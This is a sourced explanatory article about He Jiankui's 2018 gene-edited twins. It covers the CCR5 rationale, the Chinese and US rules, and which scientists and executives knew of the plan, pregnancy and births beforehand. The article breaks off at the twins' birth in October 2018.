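# Scientists who knew of He Jiankui's embryo-editing plans before the births

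## The experiment and the rules that applied to it

He Jiankui is a Chinese biophysicist whose work led in 2018 to the birth of twin girls, the first children known to have had their DNA edited as embryos. After a doctorate at Rice University in Houston and further research at Stanford, he set up a laboratory in 2012 at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He also had two genetics companies. The news of the experiment came out on 25 November 2018, and scientists in China and abroad condemned it within days. A Shenzhen court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Researchers and business people in China and the United States had heard about his plans beforehand, some more than a year ahead, but none had raised a public alarm.

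### Editing an embryo

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Bacteria evolved it as a defence against viruses. In the laboratory version, a short strand of matching RNA guides an enzyme, Cas9, to the target. Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell often repairs the break imperfectly, so that the gene stops working. The method is cheap and quick, but according to The New Yorker's *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing* (2023), it sometimes goes on to cut DNA in unintended places. In a growing embryo, it also often misses some cells, leaving a mix of edited and unedited tissue.

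Germline editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the change can pass to descendants. Changes to a patient's blood cells, by contrast, end with that patient. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) makes germline editing practical because embryologists fertilise eggs in a dish and keep the embryos there for a few days before a doctor transfers one or more to the uterus.

He Jiankui targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. A small percentage of people inherit a version of the gene that is missing 32 DNA letters, which can make them immune to the virus. He Jiankui wanted to give embryos the same protection.

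The medical case for doing so was weak. In every couple He Jiankui recruited, the husband had HIV and the wife did not, but the editing was not there to stop fathers infecting their children. Standard drugs kept the husbands' infections deeply suppressed, and his team washed the sperm to separate it from the surrounding fluid, which may contain the virus. Rita Vassena, scientific director of a group of fertility clinics, commented on his unpublished manuscript in MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) and pointed out that IVF laboratories had used this "sperm washing" for almost two decades, in thousands of patients. The edit could help only if the child was exposed to the virus later in life, and people have many ways to avoid HIV and good drugs if they catch it. The editing also carried unknown risks. Even a successful edit carried a fairly well-known one, because people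 without working CCR5 are more vulnerable to West Nile virus and more likely to die of flu.

He Jiankui defended the experiment by pointing to the stigma of HIV. People with HIV in China can lose their jobs if the infection becomes known, and he said he wanted to spare the children their parents' fate. The Associated Press announced the births in Marilynn Marchione's *Chinese researcher claims first gene-edited babies* (2018). In that report George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the few scientists to defend He Jiankui, said that HIV was a growing public health threat and that the goal was justifiable. But Church objected to the use of one of the two embryos. Tests before the transfer had shown that it carried the edit in only one of its two copies of CCR5, and a person with one working copy can still catch HIV. Using it anyway suggested to Church that the team cared more about trying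 out editing than about preventing disease.

The other twin had changes in both copies, but they were new variants rather than the natural 32-letter deletion. The team created the children without first making the same edits in laboratory immune cells and exposing them to HIV to see whether the cells survived. Fyodor Urnov, a genome-editing scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the team could have run this test.

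### The trial and its numbers

On 7 March 2017 He Jiankui applied to the ethics committee of the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital for permission to do research on people (an American university would call such a committee an institutional review board, or IRB). Jon Cohen's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Science, August 2019) describes the application, in which He Jiankui promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera, and placed the project in the tradition of IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. The application bore the signatures of seven committee members, but the hospital later disowned the approval. The committee's chairman, Lin Zhitong, was a hospital administrator who had once been a director of Direct Genomics, one of He Jiankui's companies.

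Recruitment began the same month through Baihualin, a Beijing AIDS advocacy group. On 10 June 2017 the first two couples came to the university and spent 50 minutes going through the consent forms with He Jiankui and a postdoctoral researcher. Both couples agreed to join, but how much they understood is in doubt, because the forms described the project as "AIDS vaccine development". He Jiankui told Marchione that he had made the goals and the novelty plain. The couples also had a strong reason to accept, since Chinese rules kept people with HIV out of fertility clinics and the trial offered each couple free IVF, insurance and stipends worth about $40,000 in all, by The New Yorker's estimate.

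The procedure was ordinary IVF with a gene-editing step. An embryologist washed the sperm, injected a single sperm into each egg and then added the editing tool. Three to five days later, the team removed a few cells from each embryo to check whether it had been edited. The couple could choose an edited or an unedited embryo for the transfer.

Almost every figure for the trial comes from He Jiankui, and his figures vary. He told the Associated Press that seven couples took part. Two days after that story appeared, he told a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong that eight had enrolled and one had dropped out. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely recounts this exchange in *CRISPR People* (2021). The two statements are consistent, and Chinese investigators also counted eight couples. The embryo counts are harder to reconcile. The Associated Press reported that 16 of 22 embryos were edited,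 or 73 percent. In Hong Kong, He gave a similar rate, about 70 percent, but out of 31 injected embryos. Perhaps the 22 were the ones that survived long enough for testing.

The accounts diverge most on how many women received embryos. He Jiankui told Marchione that the team had used 11 embryos in six attempts before it achieved the twin pregnancy. *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing* describes one failed attempt, with a single embryo in early 2018, and then a transfer of two embryos to the twins' mother. The court's judgment, as summarised in *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* (2020), mentions two women. But by November 2018 another woman was pregnant with a third child, so at least three women received embryos, unless the woman whose first transfer failed was also the third child's mother. No journal has published the data, and Greely told MIT Technology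 Review that he was unwilling to grant He Jiankui "the usual presumption of honesty".

### What the rules allowed

China had forbidden this kind of experiment since 2003. That year the health ministry revised its technical norms for assisted reproduction (*人类辅助生殖技术规范*). The ninth item in the norms' list of prohibitions for clinic staff bans genetically manipulating human eggs, sperm, zygotes or embryos for reproduction. The norms also bar IVF where either partner has a sexually transmitted disease, which made He Jiankui's couples ineligible. Guidelines on embryonic stem cell research from the same year prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo.

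The penalties for a breach were weak. The norms themselves set none. Under the regulation above them, the Ministry of Health's *人类辅助生殖技术管理办法* (Measures for the Administration of Human Assisted Reproductive Technology, 2001), a clinic faced a warning, a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (under $5,000 in 2018) and disciplinary action against the staff responsible. Prosecution was possible only if the conduct was a crime under some other law, and no law made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The prosecutors in 2019 therefore had to rely on the general offence of practising medicine without a licence. The legislature made implanting an edited embryo a crime in December 2020 (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

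A ban of this kind was easy to overlook. On the day of the announcement, Marchione wrote that China "outlaws human cloning but not specifically gene editing", which was a fair description of its statutes but left out the ministry's norms. US law was clearer. Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review any trial involving a heritably modified embryo, so no such trial could be approved.

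The best-known guidance on the subject came from a committee of the US National Academies, non-governmental bodies that advise the US government on science. The committee published *Human Genome Editing* on 14 February 2017, three weeks before the application to the hospital. It wrote that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted, but only following much more research", for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. It set ten conditions, the first of which was the absence of reasonable alternatives. Others limited editing to preventing serious disease, to genes convincingly shown to cause or strongly predispose to that disease, and to changes that produce a version of the gene already common in the population and associated with ordinary health. The committee also required credible data on risks and benefits, follow-up across generations, and as much transparency as the patients'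 privacy allowed.

He Jiankui maintained that his trial met them all, first at a dinner with the organisers of the Hong Kong summit and again from the stage, as Sharon Begley reported in *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos* (2019). It is hard to see how it did, since reasonable alternatives existed. A normal CCR5 gene does not cause HIV infection the way a faulty gene causes an inherited disease, and the variants the twins received were new to the human population. As for transparency, the trial entered a public registry only after the births.

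Even so, some scholars partly blame the report. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University whose father had tried to talk He Jiankui out of the experiment, told Cohen that the report had helped give rise to He Jiankui. Hurlbut said an elite group had set itself up to decide how scientists should be regulated and then failed to set a clear enough limit. Richard Hynes, a committee member, replied that it was "straining the facts" to find any permission in the text. Another member, the bioethicist Alta Charo, doubted that a call for a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui.

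Hynes is right about the committee's text, and Charo may well be right about He Jiankui. But the people He Jiankui told had to judge whether someone else's plan was permissible, and the committee's wording helped them less than a prohibition would have. The Academies announced in their own news release that heritable editing "could be allowed" for serious conditions. The committee conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were "necessarily vague" and expected societies to interpret them differently. Under China's Measures, clinics were to take ethical questions to a medical ethics committee, and He Jiankui could say that one had approved his trial. A listener could conclude from all this that the trial was reckless but lawful, and that the proper authority had already reviewed it.

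That conclusion was wrong. The same Measures required clinics to follow the ministry's norms, so a hospital committee could not approve what the norms forbade, but an American biologist would probably not have known this without looking for it. Still, a scientist who was unsure whether the trial was legal in China could have had little doubt that most of the field would object to it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, describe opposition to clinical use at the time as near-universal, and describe it as widely acknowledged that legal, professional and moral norms prohibited such use.

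### About sixty people

The most often cited count comes from Ryan Ferrell, an American publicist who later listed five dozen people who, in Cohen's words, "knew or suspected" what He Jiankui was doing before it became public. Ferrell worked for a public relations firm that He Jiankui had hired in 2015, took over his media work full time in 2018 and moved to Shenzhen that August. Ferrell called the people on his list the circle of trust. They included leading scientists in both countries, one of them a Nobel laureate, along with business executives, people who had written the National Academies report, an American IVF specialist and at least one Chinese politician. The count covers confidants, meaning people outside the team who were told of the plan, the pregnancy or the births, or who worked it out for themselves. It leaves out participants, the people who did part of the research.

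Ferrell's count shows that the secret had spread widely, but not how many people could have stopped the experiment. It includes both people who knew and people who only suspected, and both those who heard of a hope for the future and those who heard of a pregnancy. It also doesn't record who objected. Ferrell was not a neutral source, because He Jiankui was paying him. Ferrell joined the circle only after the twin pregnancy had begun, so he must have relied on what others told him or wrote down about the earlier period. Several of the people journalists have since named dispute what they are said to have known.

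A scientist who heard of the plan in 2017 could have acted before any woman received an edited embryo, but by the summer of 2018 the twins' mother was months into her pregnancy. The first press report and He Jiankui's manuscript both dated the birth to November, but journalists later established that the twins were born in October. He Jiankui registered the experiment after the birth, on 8 November, because Nature, where he hoped to publish, required registration. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), that entry exposed him.

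| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | He Jiankui begins to assemble a project team, according to Chinese investigators | Chen and colleagues |
| 7 March 2017 | Application to the HarMoniCare ethics committee, with seven signatures of approval that the hospital later disowns | Cohen |
| 10 June 2017 | First consent meeting, with two couples | Cohen |
| By January 2018 | First transfer of an edited embryo fails | Cohen |
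| April 2018 | He Jiankui tells associates that a woman is pregnant | Cohen |
| October 2018 | Birth of the twins | MIT Technology Review |
| 8 November 2018 | Trial enters a Chinese public registry | MIT Technology Review |
| 25–28 November 2018 | Press reports and He Jiankui's videos disclose the experiment; in Hong Kong he reveals another pregnancy | MIT Technology Review; Greely |
| 2019 | Birth of a third child, expected in August but unconfirmed at the time | *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* |

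## Who was told of the plan, from 2016 to early 2018

Before any woman was pregnant with an edited embryo, He Jiankui told at least six people in the United States that he wanted to make gene-edited babies. A seventh, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, discussed the idea with him but says he thought it was hypothetical. He Jiankui knew most of the seven through his sequencing company, Direct Genomics, or through a gene-editing workshop in Berkeley in January 2017. Most of the evidence is what these people told reporters after the births, when all of them had reason to remember objecting. Reporters have also quoted emails for two of them, Mello and Stephen Quake of Stanford.

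### The company's advisers

He Jiankui launched Direct Genomics in 2012 with a reported $6 million in start-up money from a Shenzhen talent programme. The company set out to revive a technique for reading DNA one molecule at a time. Quake, a bioengineer, had invented the technique, and He Jiankui had just finished his postdoctoral research in Quake's laboratory. Helicos Biosciences, the American firm Quake had co-founded to sell the technique, went bankrupt that year. Quake's introductions helped He Jiankui license the patents.

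Bill Efcavitch, the former head of research and development at Helicos, followed its technology to the new company and joined the scientific advisory board. He told Cohen that Quake had hoped the venture would bring "the phoenix back from the ashes". Steve Lombardi, a former chief executive of Helicos, helped look for investors after Quake introduced him. The board also included Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice, and Yu Jun, a co-founder of the Beijing Genomics Institute. Both were present at the first consent meeting in June 2017. Mello, of the University of Massachusetts Medical School, joined at the request of Li Weibo, a Shenzhen philanthropist who was a major investor in the company and had endowed a chair at Mello's school. A company press release also listed Quake as a board member, but he denies this and says he declined the offer.

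Embryo editing was never the company's business, and the publicist Ryan Ferrell told Cohen that He Jiankui thought any connection to it would harm the company. But the company gave him a title and regular meetings with successful people. In April 2016 he introduced himself as its chief executive when he asked to tour the laboratory of Feng Zhang, a leading CRISPR scientist in Massachusetts. The visit never took place. He Jiankui told several of the people he met through the company about the embryos.

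Quake and Efcavitch worked on sequencing, and Mello had won his Nobel Prize for discovering a way to silence genes without changing them. None of them edited genes for a living or had special knowledge of fertility medicine or the Chinese rules that governed it, but they were distinguished enough that their interest could encourage a young scientist.

### Quake and Efcavitch

The earliest dated disclosure was in August 2016, seven months before the application to the hospital, when He Jiankui visited Stanford and told Quake that he wanted to be the first to create gene-edited babies. The fullest account is in *Gene-Edited Babies* (The New York Times, April 2019), for which Quake gave a long interview and shared emails. Quake recalled calling it "a terrible idea" and asking why anyone would want to do it. When He Jiankui pushed back, Quake told his former student that if he was set on going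 ahead, he should do it properly, with approval from the Chinese equivalent of an IRB, informed consent from the couples, and a gene that met a serious medical need.

Soon afterwards He Jiankui emailed Quake to say he would take the suggestion and get local ethics approval "before we move on to the first genetic edited human baby". He asked him to keep this confidential.

That email confirms that Quake had advised seeking approval, and it shows that he was told in writing in 2016 what the approval was for. The only evidence that he objected to the plan is his own memory. In the emails he showed the newspaper, most of them from 2017 and 2018, he never tells He Jiankui to stop. *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018), which the Associated Press published a week after the news broke, doesn't mention an objection from Quake either. In it he described his advice as "very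 broad": talk to mainstream scientists, choose cases where people agree that the risks are justified, meet the highest ethical standards and publish in a peer-reviewed journal. None of this contradicts his later account, since he could well have given general advice after failing to talk He Jiankui out of the plan. But his sharpest words come from the later interview, which he gave while Stanford was investigating him.

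In June 2017 He Jiankui, Quake's former student, sent Quake a document saying that a hospital ethics committee had approved the proposal. The document was enough to meet a condition Quake had set. He Jiankui's emails that year also named CCR5 as the target.

The president of He Jiankui's university later alleged that Quake had given instructions for the experiment itself. Quake denies this, and *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* concluded that Stanford researchers had not participated.

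Efcavitch also learned of the plan early, though Cohen gives no date, and doubted that any pregnancy would be viable. He recalls asking why He Jiankui felt the need to take "that kind of risk" with his career, an objection that concerned the scientist's future more than the children's.

### The workshop at Berkeley

Late in 2016 He Jiankui emailed Mark DeWitt, a biologist at Berkeley's Innovative Genomics Institute, and the two met for coffee. Sharon Begley and Andrew Joseph reconstructed what followed in an article collected in STAT's *CRISPR*. Over the winter He Jiankui asked DeWitt several times for technical advice, mainly on how to search an edited genome for cuts in the wrong place. Then he told DeWitt that he was planning to start pregnancies with edited embryos. DeWitt told the reporters that he was aghast and argued that nothing justified such an experiment and that the technology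 was not ready.

In January 2017 He Jiankui wrote to Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley biochemist whose laboratory had turned CRISPR into an editing tool, and told her he was working to make embryo editing safer and more effective. Doudna was organising a workshop on the ethics of gene editing with William Hurlbut, a physician and bioethicist at Stanford. They had a grant of more than $215,000 from the Templeton Foundation and nearly 20 guests. None of the guests were from abroad, so she invited him.

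He Jiankui's talk at the workshop covered attempts to edit CCR5 in mice, monkeys and nonviable human embryos. He listed the unsolved safety problems and concluded that creating gene-edited humans before solving them would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". The talk seems to have impressed nobody. Chinese groups had already published similar work, one biologist challenged his analysis of off-target cuts, and another participant remembered the science as sloppy. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard noticed his "great smoothness" and lack of deep misgivings. Doudna told Cohen she had not suspected that he meant to use the method clinically. Quake had known for five months by the time of the workshop. Five weeks after it, He Jiankui applied to the hospital.

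The participants had agreed not to reveal who attended. He Jiankui named some of them on his blog.

### Hurlbut's long conversations

The workshop also began his friendship with Hurlbut, who had sat on the US President's Council on Bioethics and objects to any research that destroys embryos. The Stanford Daily's *Former Stanford postdoc criticized for creating the world's first gene-edited babies* (2018) reports that He Jiankui came to Stanford every four or five months over the next two years, and that the two men often talked for hours on the benches behind the student union. Hurlbut recalls that some conversations lasted four or five hours.

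When Hurlbut raised the moral objections to using embryos, He Jiankui asked whether only a fringe group of Americans held them, and why a one-cell embryo deserved the same regard as a suffering child. Hurlbut also questioned the choice of CCR5. He Jiankui answered by describing the stigma he had seen on a visit to an "AIDS village" where, he said, 30 percent of people had HIV. He Jiankui asked why editing to spare a child from that, if a parent wanted it, was less justified than editing out Huntington's disease.

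Hurlbut told STAT, "I knew where he was heading." In an interview with Dan Cloer, in *Genetically Modified Babies*, he said he knew that editing embryos against HIV was the long-term goal but not that He Jiankui was close to implanting one. The two statements are consistent if Hurlbut knew the goal but not the timing. His advice fits that reading. Whatever Hurlbut himself thought of the project, he told He Jiankui to go very slowly and to stay in step with the National Academies, which was sensible advice if He Jiankui still had years of preparation ahead of him.

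In early June 2017, He Jiankui met Hurlbut at Stanford and did not mention that a study was under way. Five days later, he met the first two couples in Shenzhen. He also sent Quake the approval document that month, so he was choosing what to tell each of his American advisers. Hurlbut has said he is puzzled about why others heard more than he did. He Jiankui may have told him less because Hurlbut often argued with him, but this is a guess.

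Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News also names Hurlbut's son Benjamin, a historian of biomedicine, among the Americans He Jiankui confided in, but gives no date and does not say what Benjamin learned.

### Caution in public

In July 2017 He Jiankui spoke at the annual CRISPR meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. By then he had the signed approval and two couples who had agreed to take part. He gave an update on his animal work and on the human embryos he had been editing in the laboratory since the previous November, and described the ways embryo editing could fail. His last slide showed a magazine article about Jesse Gelsinger, whose death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 had set that field back by years. He told the audience that human germline editing was going to happen soon and that they should go slowly, "because a single case of failure may kill the entire field".

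He Jiankui did not mention the trial. Many scientists at the meeting skipped his talk, and Doudna, who had co-organised the event, said it "just didn't stand out". Max Haeussler, a computational biologist who was sharing a room with him, attended and thought it odd to warn that editing embryos for birth was dangerous, because everyone there already knew it was out of the question.

The acknowledgements slide included Hurlbut's name. Hurlbut told Cohen that he had had only one deep conversation with He Jiankui by then, and that He Jiankui may have been using his name to gain credibility. Listing a well-known bioethicist would have suggested to the audience that the work had ethical supervision.

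When later accused of secrecy, He Jiankui pointed to his talks at these two meetings. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who attended both, disputed this defence in a December 2018 Xconomy interview, *JK Told Me He Was Planning This*. He said He Jiankui had presented his work on animal embryos but "did not disclose or discuss or defend his plans". The content of the talks supports Porteus's account, as someone who heard only them would have thought He Jiankui was cautious.

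### Investors, a trial and a referral

In August 2017, a month after Cold Spring Harbor, He Jiankui told Lombardi that he wanted to edit embryos and asked him to find investors for a new company. It would offer "genetic medical tourism" from China, or from Thailand if the rules there proved less strict. After CCR5, he wanted to edit genes linked to heart disease and other conditions.

Lombardi remembers repeatedly telling He Jiankui to deal with the ethics and be really sure of what he was doing. Lombardi also thought CRISPR was still too crude for embryos. But he believed somebody would do it eventually, the vision intrigued him, and he began to arrange a pitch to about half a dozen venture and private equity groups. In January 2018 He Jiankui pulled out. Of all the responses before the pregnancy, Lombardi's came closest to practical help, although he understood himself to be helping with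 a future business. It is unclear how much the potential investors heard about what they might be funding.

DeWitt learned the most. In September 2017 He Jiankui emailed him that he was going to run a clinical trial to create the first gene-edited children, had ethics committee approval, and was enrolling patients. He Jiankui asked him to keep this confidential. DeWitt did not know what to do with the information and "let it be". Over dinner in Berkeley in January 2018, He Jiankui said the trial was on track, and DeWitt says he tried again to talk him out of it. He Jiankui's draft paper on the twins later thanked DeWitt for "editing the manuscript". DeWitt told the Associated Press that he had seen the paper and given only "pretty general" feedback.

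Mello joined the Direct Genomics advisory board in October 2017, without pay. In November, during a break in a company meeting, He Jiankui approached him about using CRISPR to prevent parents from passing HIV to their children. After the meeting, Mello put He Jiankui in touch with a colleague, the infectious disease specialist Katherine Luzuriaga, for advice on "pediatric HIV transmission risks for a therapy he is contemplating". Luzuriaga replied that she looked forward to talking, and she and He Jiankui spoke briefly by phone. Her university says she did not know that her advice could be for work on edited embryos. *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reported these contacts, drawing on correspondence that the Associated Press had obtained through a public records request.

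Mello said through the university that the discussions were "hypothetical and broad", and that he had no idea He Jiankui was personally interested in human gene editing or had the means to do it. The referral fits poorly with the claim that the discussions were hypothetical, because "a therapy he is contemplating" describes somebody's own project. But the phrase does not mention embryos, and contemplating a therapy is much less than recruiting couples for one. The email suggests that Mello understood He Jiankui had something in mind, but it is not evidence that Mello knew of a trial.

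Much less is known about who in China heard of the plan. Ferrell told *The New Yorker*, in *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing*, that Xie Bingwen, a deputy head of a Shenzhen district, was "a direct supporter" who took He Jiankui to a village with many AIDS patients and influenced the choice of CCR5. If so, Xie was involved by January 2017, because He Jiankui was already presenting his CCR5 work then. Xie did not answer Cohen's requests for comment. Ferrell also described a senior Communist Party official in Beijing who offered support as long as the project was not too controversial. In both accounts, Ferrell was relying on others for anything before 2018. The American side is better documented, partly because several Americans gave interviews and one worked at a public university whose emails reporters could request.

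### The meeting with Porteus

Porteus was better placed than the other confidants to judge the plan, because he was developing CRISPR treatments for blood diseases in children and adults and had helped write the National Academies report that He Jiankui later cited in his defence.

Cohen dates He Jiankui's meeting with Porteus to January 2018, but Porteus told both Xconomy and the Associated Press that it took place in February. STAT reports that He Jiankui emailed in January to ask for a meeting and came to Porteus's office one evening the following month, which could explain the discrepancy. A January 2019 news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society also puts a few weeks between the email and the visit, so February is the more likely date.

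He Jiankui came with a graduate student. He first described monkey experiments in which he had transferred edited embryos without getting a pregnancy, and Porteus took this for a routine update. Then He Jiankui said that he had approval from an ethics board and would now start in humans. Porteus says he berated him for the next half-hour or more, telling him that there was no medical justification, that the plan did not come close to meeting the Academies' conditions, that he had not discussed it publicly, and that he was putting the whole field at risk. He Jiankui sat flushed and silent. Porteus came to think that his visitor had been "looking for someone to tell him it was a great thing to do". He urged He Jiankui to talk to senior colleagues and the authorities in China, which left it up to He Jiankui whether to tell them. Porteus assumed that he had dissuaded him.

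Hurlbut admonished He Jiankui on the same visit, but more gently, because he wanted the conversations to continue. Hurlbut reminded him that he had a bright future and a new baby, and warned that he could be humiliated.

When He Jiankui met Porteus in February, the first transfer of an edited embryo had already taken place and failed, so what he told Porteus about starting in humans was false. The twins' mother was not yet pregnant. He Jiankui's email announcing the pregnancy in early April put the transfer ten days earlier, in late March. Begley and Joseph thought the pregnancy might have begun by the February meeting, but they were working from a mistaken November birth date. After that meeting, at which Porteus shouted at He Jiankui, there were still some weeks in which a hospital or a health ministry could have prevented the twins' birth.

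### Advice on a plan already under way

He Jiankui's experiment had signed approval from March 2017 and participants from 10 June, but he still consulted people about it as a future experiment. Hurlbut, Lombardi and Porteus all gave advice on whether or how to begin. *The New Yorker* reports that some of the dozens of scientists he contacted in 2017 and 2018 later felt duped, because he had asked them questions and hypotheticals without revealing the trial. In 2017 he asked James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, whether it was acceptable to modify an embryo's genes. Watson wrote back "Make people better", and He Jiankui hung the note in his laboratory.

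The deception matters for judging the confidants because He Jiankui presented the trial as an idea, which made private objection look sufficient. Arguing with someone is a reasonable response to a bad idea, but a poor one to a trial that is already enrolling patients. The deception does not explain everyone's response, though. DeWitt knew that enrolment had begun, and Quake and Porteus both knew that He Jiankui claimed to have approval for what he had said he wanted to do.

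The table shows what each person had learned before the April 2018 emails. It omits Deem and Yu Jun because they attended a consent meeting, which raises the question of whether they took part in the project as well as what they knew.

| Confidant | Knew of the intention | Knew of an approval | Knew of a running trial | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake | August 2016 | June 2017 | No report of it | His recollection for the 2016 meeting, then emails (The New York Times) |
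| Bill Efcavitch | Early, date unknown | No report of it | No report of it | His recollection (Cohen) |
| Mark DeWitt | Winter of 2016–17 | September 2017 | September 2017 | His account of conversations and an email (STAT) |
| William Hurlbut | During 2017, as a long-term goal | No report of it | No, by his account | His recollections (STAT; Cloer) |
| Steve Lombardi | August 2017 | No report of it | No report of it | His recollection (Cohen) |
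| Craig Mello | Disputed: he says the November 2017 talk was hypothetical | No report of it | No report of it | Emails and a university statement (Choi and Marchione) |
| Matthew Porteus | February 2018 (January in Cohen) | At the same meeting | No: he heard that it was about to start | His recollection (Xconomy; STAT) |

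## Who was told of the pregnancy and the births, April to November 2018

In early April 2018 He Jiankui emailed several people connected with his company, Direct Genomics, to tell them that a woman was pregnant after receiving edited embryos. Until then his confidants had mostly heard about a plan, and those who argued with him could hope to change his mind before he acted. The birth was expected before the end of the year.

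### The April emails

He Jiankui announced the pregnancy by email on the day he learned of it, under the subject line "Success!". The recipients included Quake, Mello and Efcavitch, whose replies or recollections of the news differ.

Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" and said he hoped the woman would carry to term. The New York Times quotes no criticism from his reply.

Mello objected at length. He wrote that he was glad for He Jiankui but would "rather not be kept in the loop on this". In the emails that Choi and Marchione obtained, Mello told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health, and said he did not want anyone to think he approved. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Mello also wrote that editing CCR5 met no "true unmet medical need" and that the treatment was "feeding fear about HIV". The point about fear challenged He Jiankui's main argument, which was about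 stigma. Mello ended by wishing the patient luck.

His objection is the only written one from April that has come to light, and he sent it to He Jiankui, who already knew everything in it. Asking not to hear more also made him less likely to learn of anything worse. After objecting, he stayed on the company's advisory board for another eight months and went to a company meeting in China in November, about a week before the Hong Kong summit. His resignation came on 6 December, after the births had become public. Staying on the board kept him in contact with He Jiankui, though it did not make him a participant.

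Efcavitch told Cohen that he was "secretly hoping" the attempt would fail, because he thought He Jiankui was much more likely to be demonised than lionised. Efcavitch had also worried about the scientist's reputation in their earlier conversation. If the attempt had failed, the couple would have lost the pregnancy.

At least two of the people who had argued hardest against the plan seem to have heard nothing that spring. Porteus still assumed he had talked He Jiankui out of it. Rudolf Jaenisch, an MIT biologist whose team produced the first CRISPR-edited mice, had heard of the plan before any pregnancy and told He Jiankui it "was nuts". According to MIT Technology Review, He Jiankui kept detailed records of who supported him and told Jaenisch nothing more. He Jiankui may have picked the April recipients because he expected them to be pleased, though Mello was not.

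Before replying, Quake forwarded the email to someone he described as a senior gene-editing expert, whose name he removed before showing the exchange to The New York Times. He told the newspaper that he had wanted advice, but the message as quoted contains no request for it. Quake began with "FYI", wrote that this was probably the first human germline editing, and predicted big news if the woman carried to term. He added that he had urged He Jiankui to get ethics approval and understood that He Jiankui had done so. Quake also described the goal as helping HIV-positive parents conceive. The free IVF gave the couples that help, but the editing had nothing to do with it.

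The expert replied that just the week before, he had told someone he assumed it had already happened. Quake found this "very blasé" and remembers noticing that the expert did not urge him to notify anybody. The reply suggests that some specialists were already discussing the possibility of an edited pregnancy without having heard from He Jiankui.

### Ferrell, Zhang and Pei

The same month, He Jiankui asked Ryan Ferrell to work for him full time. Ferrell, who had a degree in neuroscience and had studied Chinese in Beijing, was alarmed to hear that a woman was pregnant. In *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing*, he recalls thinking that she could not have understood what she had done, because CRISPR was not ready. Ferrell took the job anyway, reasoning that the birth would be an enormous story whatever he did. He also thought he might have some influence over He Jiankui, which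 he now calls "a very naïve thought".

In Shenzhen, the laboratory's record-keeping appalled Ferrell. Someone there had deleted raw data from the animal studies that were supposed to show the procedure was safe. He Jiankui denies that there were problems with the records and says the team later recovered the data. Ferrell recalls telling He Jiankui to stop implanting embryos, give the pregnant woman and her twins his full attention, and look for what could have gone wrong.

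Ferrell says he demanded that He Jiankui, who was paying him, stop the transfers. Ferrell is the only source for this, and nobody else who knew of the pregnancy has described making such a request. He Jiankui continued the transfers. According to the New Yorker article, six women received edited embryos over the whole trial, though it doesn't give dates. By November, one of them was carrying a third gene-edited child.

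Ferrell also tried to make He Jiankui more cautious by introducing him to John Zhang, who runs IVF clinics in New York. They met in August 2018, when He Jiankui was in the United States on company business. Zhang had become famous in 2016 for a baby with DNA from three people. Zhang had done the transfer in Mexico because the technique was banned in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration censured him. Ferrell expected the meeting to be sobering, but he said the two men "instantly, unfortunately, became friends".

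In his notes on the meeting, He Jiankui wrote that Zhang "encouraged me to move on to clinical trial and ignore the ethics controversy". The two planned a for-profit centre for gene editing and related techniques on the island of Hainan, where China had relaxed its rules on new medical treatments. They went there in October to discuss it with provincial officials. A draft of their presentation forecast revenue of $140 million a year.

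Zhang described a much smaller role. He first told Cohen that he knew He Jiankui only from an academic meeting. After Cohen presented details of their dealings, Zhang confirmed a "scientific brainstorm" and said they had discussed the potential for a clinic. He said that he had nothing to do with the edited babies and considered CRISPR too unreliable for such work. He did not respond to The New Yorker. The note is weak evidence against Zhang, since He Jiankui wrote it and tended to record good news. Even if the note is accurate, it describes the clinical trial as still to come, when the twins' mother was already about five months pregnant. Zhang may have encouraged a trial without knowing that one was under way.

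Pei Duanqing, one of the organisers of the Hong Kong summit, directed a Chinese Academy of Sciences stem-cell institute in Guangzhou and had helped write the 2017 National Academies report, so he could have judged both the science and the Chinese rules. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that He Jiankui said he had informed Pei of the implanted embryos a few months before the summit, and that Pei criticised him strongly. In The New Yorker's version, Pei was furious, called the research an embarrassment and warned He Jiankui that he would go to jail. Pei declined to discuss the matter with Cohen because an investigation was going on. Cohen's account therefore rests on what He Jiankui told other people, and The New Yorker gives no source for its version. If these accounts are right, Pei predicted the outcome better than any of the Americans did, and he knew of the pregnancy well before his fellow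 organisers were discussing rumours.

Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Rice, may have been the best informed. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, relays a 2022 STAT report that Deem regularly received data from the trial in 2017 and 2018, including DNA sequences from the edited children. STAT relied on one unnamed source, and Deem denies the report through his lawyers.

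### The births, the two hospitals and the announcement

In mid-October He Jiankui emailed Quake again: "Great news! the baby is born". He asked Quake to keep the news confidential and to meet him in San Francisco, because he wanted help with "how to announce the result, PR and ethics". Quake agreed to meet. The twins were quite premature and stayed in hospital for several weeks.

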